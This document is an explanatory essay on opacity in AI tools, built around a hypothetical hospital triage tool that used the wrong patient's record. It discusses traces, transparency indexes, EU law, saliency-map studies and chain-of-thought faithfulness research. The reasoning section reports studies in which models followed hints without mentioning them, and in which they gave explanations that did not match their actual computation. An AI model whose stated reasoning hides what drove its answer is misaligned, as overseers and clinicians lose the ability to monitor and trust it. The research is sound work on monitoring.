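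Developers have reason to resist deeper access because a leak could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They compare the second arrangement to international inspections of nuclear facilities. They acknowledge that designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

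*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which treats query access as the minimum for an audit, points out that queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This position is about the minimum access an audit needs, while the other is about what an audit can achieve with query access alone, so the two are compatible. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. The hospital would then know, for example, if nobody had checked the instruction text.

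## Opening a tool through its records and documentation

Records access lets an auditor look up what a tool's parts did, which an auditor with only query access has to infer from the tool's answers. The most useful record of a single answer is usually a trace, which lists the steps the tool took to produce that answer in the order they happened. Documentation is more general and describes how a network or tool is supposed to work and how it performed in tests.

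### A trace of one message

Suppose J. Novak, who had a heart attack last spring, writes to the hospital about chest pain and the tool ranks his message as low. The trace might look like this:

| Time | Step | Input | Output | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:02.1 | Receive message | Web form from patient 20731 (J. Novak, born 1958) | Message text | Portal 3.2 |
| 08:14:02.2 | Filter words | Message text | Same text, nothing deleted | Word list 12 |
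| 08:14:02.3 | Look up record | "Novak, J." | Record 48816 (J. Novak, born 1991, no heart disease) | Lookup 2.4 |
| 08:14:02.9 | Combine texts | Instruction, record extract, message | One text of 1,100 tokens | Instruction 7 |
| 08:14:03.0 | Query network | The combined text | 58 | Model file A, 8-bit |
| 08:14:04.4 | Apply cut-off | 58 | "Low" | Cut-off 70 |

The trace shows that the lookup returned the record of a different J. Novak, probably because the software searched by name even though it had the patient's number. The engineer can then check the version column. If version 2.4 went live the evening before, she can look at what changed in it and find every other message it handled.

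The trace doesn't prove that the wrong record caused the low ranking. To test that, the engineer can put the right record into the combined text and run the same network again. If the score rises to 82, the mix-up was enough to push the message below the cut-off. If it stays at 58, the low score has another cause, which the hospital has to find as well as fixing the mix-up. The engineer may need to run each version several times if the network's scores vary between runs.

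Queries would have been a poor way to find this fault. A nurse who sent the message again would get another low score. If she added "I had a heart attack last spring" and the score went up, she might conclude that the network doesn't use patients' records, when it had used the record it was given. Access to the network's internals would have been no better, because the mistake happened before the network ran.

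Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, would call most of this accidental opacity, which has avoidable causes such as secrecy, missing documentation or a badly designed interface. They contrast it with "per se" opacity, which corresponds roughly to model opacity. In one of their examples, a welfare agency rejects applicants automatically without giving reasons. After an audit, it starts giving specific reasons, citing the rules and offering an appeal. The system is as complex as before, but applicants can now challenge its decisions.

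The paper also connects accidental opacity, less convincingly, with Boge's idea of opacity in training. An engineer with better training records could see what data the network was trained on and when, but she still couldn't follow how its billions of parameters got their values.

### Trace viewers

Software that records traces usually gives each step an identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of the step that started it. In many systems such a step is called a span. A trace viewer uses the identifiers to draw a tree and the times to draw a timeline. As a tree, the trace of Novak's message would look roughly like this:

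- Rank message (2.3 seconds)
  - Receive message (0.1)
  - Filter words (0.1)
  - Prepare input (0.7)
    - Look up record (0.6)
    - Combine texts (0.1)
  - Query network (1.4)
  - Apply cut-off (less than 0.1)

Clicking a step opens its input and output. The timeline shows the same steps as bars, with longer bars for slower steps, so an engineer can see that the network took most of the time. The tree is more useful for finding which step supplied a wrong value.

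The message tool always takes the same steps, but an agent, a tool in which the network chooses the next action, may take hundreds that nobody planned. In *See What Your Agent Did*, the data-software company Redpanda describes a viewer that places each call to outside software under the turn in which the network made it, with the call's arguments, result and duration. The resulting tree can have gaps. According to Redpanda's documentation, if a slow connection or a failed service causes a step's record to arrive before the record of the step that started it, the viewer has nowhere to attach it.

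Users of the same viewer can filter for failed operations, or for those that took more than five seconds. Neither filter would find the fault in Novak's case, because the lookup took 0.6 seconds and was recorded as successful. To find the fault, someone has to compare the two dates of birth.

That is easy with six steps, but Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, notes that the transcript of a single agent run can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Its program Docent is meant to help people read such transcripts. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, it analyses them after an evaluation and identifies which kinds of failure, or which faults in the test environment, are causing the results.

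One example in Transluce's documentation compares two OpenAI programming models, GPT-5.1 Codex and the earlier GPT-5 Codex. The newer model did worse on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The suggested analysis is to find the tasks on which the newer model does worse on average, compare a failed run on each task with the successful ones, summarise the main failures, and then check whether avoiding them made a difference to the runs that succeeded. The last step matters because a mistake that also appears in the successful runs probably isn't what made the others fail.

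A coding agent writes each of these analyses as a Python program that people can read, change and rerun, so they can check which traces the analysis compared. Any summary that a language model writes still needs checking against the traces, since the model can misread them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source tool called Inspect Scout for similar work. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* argues that transcripts help people understand why an agent fails, not just how often. This matters in a test of ability because the environment may cause a failure. If an agent fails a task because a file it needs is missing, its score is weak evidence of what the network can do.

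Both programs are mainly for people who run evaluations, but a hospital could use the same method to compare chest-pain messages that the tool ranked too low with similar ones that it ranked correctly. If most of the messages ranked too low came from patients who share a surname and initial with someone else, the hospital would have good reason to suspect the lookup.

### What a trace leaves out

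The trace records the network's input and output, but not the computation between them. It can still make the methods in earlier sections more useful, because it preserves the exact input and the version of the network. With those, the engineer can run the network again and read its activations.

Saving the activations themselves would be expensive. Suppose the network has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per layer for each token, and stores each activation in 2 bytes. For an input of 1,100 tokens, that is

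32 × 4,096 × 1,100 × 2 ≈ 288 million bytes

or about 288 megabytes, while the text itself takes up about 5 kilobytes. It makes more sense to keep the text and recalculate the activations when someone needs them, as long as the hospital also keeps the old versions of the network.

Privacy is harder to deal with. The combined text in Novak's trace contains his message and another man's medical history, and anyone who investigates the error can read both. A hospital can reduce this risk by logging only record numbers. That would have been enough to find this error, because the trace would show patient 20731 next to record 48816. But to check whether an out-of-date record caused an error, the engineer would need to know what the record contained at the time, so the record system would have to keep its old versions.

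Deleting traces early protects privacy but can make errors impossible to check, as with Nabla's deletion of its audio recordings. A trace also contains only what its designers set it to record. If the log records that text was "filtered" but not the text before and after, nobody can tell whether the filter removed the word "chest".

The supplier or the hospital writes the trace, so a patient who receives a copy has to trust that it matches what happened. An Austrian credit-scoring case that reached the EU's highest court began partly because a company's account of a score didn't seem to match the score it had used.

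### Model cards, system cards and published prompts

A trace records one event. The documents that AI companies publish describe a network or product in general, and three kinds are common:

| Document | What it describes | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A network | Intended uses, an outline of the training data, test results, known limitations |
| System card | A model or product as the company releases it | Tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and the safeguards the company added |
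| Published system prompt | One part of a tool | The wording of the standing instructions in a named product on a certain date |

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each model come with a model card, a short report on its uses and its performance for different groups of people. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, which can run to hundreds of pages. Despite its name, a system card from the maker of a network doesn't cover the tools that other companies build with it. Published prompts, such as xAI's for Grok, are the most exact of these three kinds of documentation but cover the least.

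For the hospital, a model card might show that nobody had tested the network on medical messages. A system card might show how often the network gave dangerous medical advice in tests. If the supplier published its instruction text, a nurse could check whether it tells the network to score prescription requests as routine. None of these documents would mention the lookup that mixed up two patients. That would be in the supplier's change log, if the supplier kept one.

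Model cards and technical reports often give few details even about the network. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that many large developers leave essential facts about the model out of these documents. Documentation may list the kinds of input and output, such as text or images, and leave the rest as a black box.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

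The index scores companies that develop foundation models, which are large networks that many different tools can use. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses, and each yes earns a point. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use.

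In the edition of December 2025, the average was 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest score, 14. Wan and colleagues divide the 13 companies into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

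DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their networks' parameters, but Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still gives them low transparency scores of 32 and 26. An engineer can download either company's network and read every parameter without learning much about the data used to train it.

The averages for individual topics vary widely:

| Topic | Average share of points | One of the questions |
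|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | How much data was there? |
| Usage data | 25% | How do people use the model? |
| Computing power | 26% | How much did the final training run need? |
| Model information | 38% | Which other models does this one derive from? |
| Model behaviour policy | 67% | What is the default system prompt? |
| Release | 69% | Does the company serve a compressed copy? |

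Several questions are directly relevant to tool opacity. Seven companies disclosed which models their own model derives from, which Cursor did not do when it launched Composer 2. Every company published a change log, but six published no rules for naming and retiring versions, so customers may struggle to be sure which version they are using. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned all four points for behaviour policy, including one for disclosing the system prompt of at least one product. The 69% for release is an average over eight questions, so it doesn't show how many companies disclosed whether they serve compressed copies.

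Cursor and Nabla weren't among the 13 companies, and neither were most firms that build tools on other companies' networks. A hospital could buy a tool based on IBM's model and still know nothing about the tool's word filter. The score measures disclosure, not quality, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes.

For some questions, a company can earn the point without giving the public an answer, by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming who does. Writer, for example, scored 100% on usage data although it disclosed that it lacks information from the businesses that deploy its model about how heavily people use it and for what. Such a statement is still useful because people learn whom to ask next.

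The average was 58 in 2024, so it seems to have fallen by 17 points in a year. Much of that drop could come from changes in the index. Fifty-five of the 100 questions were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter. Stanford CRFM also reports that the share of contacted companies that prepared their own reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that do this tend to score higher because they can add facts that weren't public before.

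However, there is some evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score remained one of the highest.

When a company didn't submit a report, the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search too. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 questions per company and less on eight. The researchers had to check everything the agent found, because some of it only looked relevant. If specialists miss this much public information, a hospital's purchasing department would probably miss more.

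### Who must document what under the EU AI Act

The index depends on voluntary disclosure, while the EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, much as earlier sections distinguished networks from tools. It also distinguishes providers, who develop a model or system, from deployers, who use a system in their work. For the message tool, the model provider might be Meta or Alibaba, the system provider is the supplier, and the deployer is the hospital.

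| Article | Who must inform whom | What they must provide | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Model's provider to companies that build it into systems | The model's capabilities and limits, how to integrate it, and information about its training data | August 2, 2025 |
| 13 | High-risk system's provider to deployers | Instructions for use, including accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
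| 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | In practice, presumably December 2, 2027 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, now start in December 2027. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. Article 86 covers only systems for the listed uses, so it can have little effect until their rules apply in December 2027.

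The message tool might fall under emergency patient triage, which is on the list, but that category may not cover software that ranks written messages. The tool could also count as a medical device. If it fits neither category, Articles 13 and 86 don't apply to it.

Under Article 53, the provider of a model with a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare documentation for downstream companies, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. This exception applies only if the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use are public. So the supplier of the message tool would have the network, but perhaps no document describing how it behaves on medical text. The supplier could test this, and would need to if the tool is high-risk, because Article 13 requires it to tell the hospital about accuracy and known risks.

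High-risk systems must record events automatically, and Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret these logs. Deployers generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't require a log as detailed as the one for Novak's message, and a log that recorded only the final ranking wouldn't have exposed the wrong record.

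Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. Novak would be entitled to know what part the tool played and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require an account of the network's internal calculation. A hospital with a good trace could tell him that the tool had ranked his message using someone else's medical history.

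### The Court of Justice on explanations and trade secrets

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, provides a similar one in Article 15, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 15 is narrower than Article 86 in one way, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a nurse reads Novak's message and makes up her own mind, he may have no claim under Article 15.

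The EU's Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, decided what this information must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The firm told her little about how it had reached her score, except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her also indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that had led to the refusal.

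An Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the firm hadn't explained enough. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to tell her. His list included the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, and the value it had given her for each factor. He also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

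The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025, that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their personal data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow it. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its calculations are too complex.

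Formulas still have a use. The expert wanted the formula so that someone could check the firm's account, not to help CK understand it. Herrera and Calderón similarly recommend different explanations for different roles, with technical detail for auditors and plain reasons for the people affected.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out the cause. Novak could learn that different wording would have raised his score without learning about the wrong record. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" should prevent this, but the hospital could meet it only if it had kept the trace.

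The ruling doesn't settle how closely an explanation of a deep network must match the network's calculation. The Vienna expert assumed that the firm's score came from a formula the firm could hand over. A company that uses a deep network could disclose which data went in and how changes to them affect the score. It might not be able to state the principles by which the network combines the data, but under the Court's reasoning it would still owe an explanation.

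The Court held that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to pass on to the person affected. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The GDPR doesn't allow this, the Court held, because a country can't fix the result of the weighing in advance.

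The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data. In Novak's trace, for example, the record that lowered his score belongs to another patient. The hospital could tell him that the tool had used the wrong patient's record, but not show him that record. If he doubted that account, the authority or court could read the full trace and decide how much of it he should see.

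## Explanations that tools show to their users

Novak would have to ask the hospital why his message ranked low, and someone would have to look it up. Many tools instead show an explanation with every output. A program that reads X-rays may show a heatmap beside its diagnosis, and a chatbot may show reasoning that it wrote before its answer. These explanations concern the network and usually leave out the filters, lookups and cut-offs around it, even though the tool presents them as the reason for its output.

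Suppose the message tool starts adding a line such as "Low: muscle pain after exercise, no heart disease, routine prescription request." Researchers could evaluate it by at least three measures:

| Measure | What they would find out |
|---|---|
| Trust | How far the nurse believes the tool's rankings |
| Accuracy | Whether she ranks more messages correctly with the line than without it |
| Faithfulness | Whether those considerations produced the score |

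A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on another. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had studied how people use medical advice they believe comes from an AI. Non-experts trusted such advice as much as advice from a person. Experts rated it as less reliable, but it influenced their decisions as much as it influenced those of non-experts, so a survey of the experts' trust would have predicted their decisions poorly.

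### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions, including fluid around the lungs and enlarged heart structures. The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and three others marked the same images separately, which showed how closely radiologists agree.

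One of the measures was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the most representative point of a heatmap or a radiologist's marking fell inside the outline. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average hit rate across nine of the ten findings of 59.9% for a method based on Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists. The other six methods also did worse than the radiologists.

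Some correct locations take little skill to find, because certain abnormalities are nearly always in the same place. Gosai and colleagues told GPT-4 which abnormality an X-ray contained and asked it to choose the grid square where the abnormality was most prominent. For enlarged hearts, it consistently chose squares near the centre and was right 89.1% of the time, compared with an average of 39.1% over the nine findings. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore compares each marked box with boxes of the same size in other positions. The radiologists' boxes did better than these controls in all four versions of the comparison, while the classifiers' locations did not.

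A low hit rate can mean that a heatmap misrepresents what the network used, or that the heatmap is right and the network used something other than the disease. If one of DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifiers relied on the letter that marks the patient's left side, a faithful heatmap would highlight the letter and count as a miss. Saporta and colleagues' comparison measures agreement with radiologists, which is not one of the three measures in the table.

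### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Agreement with radiologists would still be useful if wrong diagnoses came with odd-looking heatmaps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a type of image network that uses attention. Both had learned from X-rays taken at one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. Each then made 303,768 decisions about images from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the place.

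The researchers scored each heatmap by how much it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heatmap's total, the enrichment is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. They then checked whether enrichment separated correct findings from false alarms, and compared it with the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was from the cut-off. These are the areas under the ROC curve for the convolutional network, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

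| Place | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

Using confidence and enrichment together didn't help. Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector on the NIH data, with and without enrichment, and could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site for either network. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, enrichment made the detector worse. The detector was fitted to NIH data in which, at a given level of confidence, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms, but in Hanoi they were less likely to.

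The way this network calculates its score helps explain the weak results. Its last step is equivalent to combining the channels into one grid of evidence for a finding, averaging the grid and adding a constant b. Grad-CAM displays the positive part of the same grid. If the grid has four cells containing 6, 2, 0 and 0, the score is b + 2 wherever those numbers are. A confident false alarm requires high values somewhere in the grid, and they tend to be in the chest, as they are for a correct finding. The transformer calculates its score differently, but Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP heatmaps didn't reveal its errors either.

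Enrichment is a crude summary, since a heatmap on the wrong lung would score as well as one on the correct one. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't show the heatmaps to doctors, who might notice something that the ratio doesn't capture.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed heatmaps to clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study in *JAMA*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

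Each participant judged two cases without AI, which gave an average baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six other cases came with a model's predictions. Three of these used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. By random assignment, 226 participants also saw heatmaps and 231 saw only the predictions. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

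| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore give some protection, but full protection is unlikely, because even an improvement of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. With the standard model, heatmaps seemed to add 1.5 points, but the intervals with and without heatmaps overlap heavily.

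The heatmaps made the models' bias fairly obvious. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap that highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, outside the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. The heatmap correctly showed the fault in this example, so a more faithful one might not have helped. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

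The participants were completing a survey and might treat a heatmap differently at work. A clinician who uses the same tool every day might learn to recognise suspicious heatmaps, or might stop looking at them.

### Later trials

Explanations have looked more helpful in some later studies, which used different tasks and usually fewer people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. The explanations raised their average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

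In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that had performed well in laboratory tests but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from a hospital in Australia. Forty radiographers and 54 students each judged three examinations, first unaided, then with a heatmap and later with the model's diagnosis. The feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong or when students looked at images with an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, even though its feedback often helped them. Nobody judged the images twice without feedback, so part of any improvement could have come from a second look.

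*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports a small study of a program that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. Participants became less confident after a wrong prediction and more confident after a correct one. Both changes were larger when participants saw an explanation, but the results were too uncertain to be sure that the explanation made a difference. If it did, explanations would help people decide when to rely on a tool.

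*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attributions were more often associated with better opinions of a tool, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

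Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when an explanation seemed very reassuring or the clinicians were short of time. None of these later trials repeated Jabbour and colleagues' test of a deliberately biased model on a similar scale, so it is still unclear how much protection heatmaps offer.

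### Written reasoning and the hint test

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and many tools display some version of this text. Unlike a heatmap, the text is part of the process, because each piece becomes input for the next. But the model can also use information it never writes down. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats such text as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer.

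Those mechanisms are hard to read, so researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their findings as showing that language models can write justifications for answers that really come from superficial cues in the prompt.

In a typical test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and it answers C. They ask again with a hint, such as "a professor told me it's B", and the model answers B. They then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

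Suppose they do this with 1,000 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer 220 times. When they ask the questions again without a hint, it switches to the same answer 20 times by chance, so the hint probably caused about 200 of the switches. If the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning in 60 cases, it disclosed the hint's influence about 30% of the time. Questions on which the model ignored the hint don't count, because there was no influence to disclose.

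Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, these models mentioned the hints they had used at the following rates:

| Model | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% |

Both models date from early 2025, and the rates apply to these hints, not to reasoning in general. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but it may need to write down intermediate results to get a long calculation right. The test also doesn't measure whether the model meant to hide anything.

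Later studies suggest that the result depends on the model and the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That comparison used MMLU questions and only one kind of hint, about what the user believed. "Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild" looked for contradictions instead of planting hints. For example, a model might answer yes to two questions that can't both have that answer and give a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful in this study too, but not entirely faithful.

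### Changing the text

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, much as they change activations inside a network. *Lie to Me* describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or rephrased it.

The hospital's engineer could try this if the message tool's network wrote out its reasoning. Suppose the text includes the sentence "The gym explains the pain" and the score is 58. She changes the sentence to "The gym does not explain the pain" and lets the network continue. If the score rises to 80, the sentence affected it. If the score stays at 58, the message itself or other sentences in the reasoning may have been enough to keep it low.

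*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites an objection by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Attribution graphs offer some evidence of those internal workings. Lindsey and colleagues used them to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model gave that explanation after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer, but a user might easily mistake it for a record of the calculation.

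Faithfulness also differs from monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect what matters from the text. *Lie to Me* describes a study in which models could appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they left out key factors. For example, the message tool's network could produce an accurate explanation that it took the gym into account, but a nurse would miss the main reason for the score if the explanation left out that the request for a prescription had lowered it much more.

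### Raw reasoning and summaries

The text a tool shows its users may not be the model's reasoning. When OpenAI launched its o1 models in 2024, ChatGPT hid the raw reasoning and showed a model-written summary. DeepSeek's R1 showed the raw text. When users see only a summary, a hint test on the raw reasoning doesn't establish how often they would learn about the hint. If a model mentions a hint in 39% of cases and the summary keeps four-fifths of those mentions, users see the hint mentioned in about 31% of cases. A summary can also add a reason that wasn't in the raw reasoning.

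Hiding the raw text creates tool opacity on top of any model opacity. A trace could reduce the tool opacity by keeping both the raw text and the summary for an investigator to compare, although the raw text might contain private information that the summary left out.

Written reasoning can be useful even when nobody knows how faithful it is, because it often repeats parts of the input. In Novak's case, the lookup fetched the record of another man, born in 1991. If the raw reasoning included "patient born in 1991, no heart disease", a nurse who knew that Novak was born in 1958 would notice the mistake. A summary such as "low-risk patient with muscle pain" would leave out the birth year. Neither text would show that a manager had raised the cut-off, because the software applied the cut-off after the network had finished.

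### Explaining decisions about individual patients

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against relying on such explanations, saying that current methods are unlikely to justify decisions about individual patients.

A heatmap shows where in an image the network found something, but not what it found. Suppose it highlights the lower left lung in an X-ray that the network labels as pneumonia. The network could have responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would consider relevant. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was the cloudy patch. The heatmap then seems to confirm her opinion, although it would look the same in all three cases.

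Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2021. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term for the result, "ersatz understanding", meaning a false impression of understanding the black box better. There is also some evidence that more transparency can make people less careful. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi cited a study in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when it showed its formula than when it showed nothing. The formula accurately described the model, so unfaithfulness can't explain that result.

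Ghassemi and her co-authors preferred thorough testing, both where a model is developed and elsewhere, to requiring medical AI to provide explanations. Chapagai and colleagues' results support local testing. At Stanford, the convolutional network could still rank X-rays by how likely they were to show fluid in the lungs, but with the cut-off from its original hospital it detected only 0.8% of the cases. Finding this problem didn't require a heatmap, and adjusting the cut-off on local images could reduce it.

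The usual reply is that explanations help developers find faults. Ghassemi agrees, and in her talk she recommended using explanations to audit models for errors and bias. An explanation method that is too unreliable for one patient can still be informative across many. Suppose a network relies on a hospital's label, and the heatmap highlights the label in 30% of the X-rays. A developer who looks at 200 heatmaps will see the label highlighted in about 60 of them, and can then edit it out and run the network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers. A doctor looking at one patient's heatmap has a 70% chance of not seeing the label highlighted, and even if she does see it, she may not know whether the label affected the network's output.

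Not everyone accepts this division. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explainable AI against its medical critics. One difficulty for the critics is that validation measures a tool's performance across a group of patients, while a doctor has to decide about one. A nurse using a tool that ranks 95% of messages correctly gets no sign that Novak's message is among the other 5%.

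She doesn't need an explanation of the network to catch some errors, though. If the screen displayed the date of birth and medical history that the tool had used, she could compare them with Novak's. The software could copy those facts directly from the network's input, so their accuracy wouldn't depend on a heatmap or an explanation generated by the model. The comparison would show her that the tool had used the wrong record, but not how the network had weighed it.
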